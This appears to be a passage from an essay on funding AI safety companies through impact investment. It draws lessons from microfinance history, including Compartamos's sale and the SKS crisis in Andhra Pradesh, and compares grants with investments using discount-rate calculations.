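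The sale was a success for recycling capital, because charities and a development agency owned about two thirds of the company and could spend their gains on other projects. But it also shows the risk of relying on such owners to protect a mission. They had enough votes to insist on lower interest rates but didn't, perhaps because they thought profits would let the company reach more people. Shareholders who all care about AI risk could make the same choice at a safety company, so donors shouldn't treat sympathetic shareholders as a mission lock.

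A later randomised trial in Mexico found that Compartamos's loans brought borrowers modest benefits and little sign of harm, but didn't transform their lives. Early supporters had certainly overstated the benefits, though critics may have overstated the harm too. Brest and Born consider microfinance one of the few fields where researchers have measured such outcomes. For years, investors had treated growth in lending as proof of impact, much as an AI safety fund might cite the number of companies using its monitors.

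High prices matter less in AI safety, where the customers are mostly businesses, such as AI labs, that can afford to be overcharged for testing. But a scandal at one company can damage a whole field. In 2010 the Indian microfinance company SKS sold shares to the public. Within months, the state of Andhra Pradesh blamed aggressive lenders for a series of suicides and restricted their business, and borrowers stopped repaying careful lenders as well as reckless ones. If a certified AI agent caused a disaster because its auditor had missed a flaw, careful auditors could lose customers too.

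### The tenfold comparison

For Founders Pledge, Halstead and Hillebrandt checked the climate claims of an impact investing platform reputed to evaluate its impact well. They found important gaps in its evaluation and concluded that effective donations probably did more than ten times as much good.

The figure doesn't carry over to AI safety. It is rough even for climate, because the best climate charities mostly try to change policy, and the tonnes of emissions they prevent are hard to estimate. The check is still worth copying. If a leading evaluator leaves gaps in a field where everyone agrees on the unit of measurement, a safety fund's account of its own impact deserves at least as much suspicion.

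Even if a grant does ten times as much direct good as an investment in a safety startup, the investment could still be the better choice once returns are counted. If it pays out after eight years and the safety discount rate is 20%, it would have to return almost four times the money invested to match the grant. At a rate of 5%, a return of about 1.6 times would beat both the grant and ordinary investments that grow by 7% a year. Traditional venture funds have come close to 1.6 times on average, but impact funds have fallen well short.
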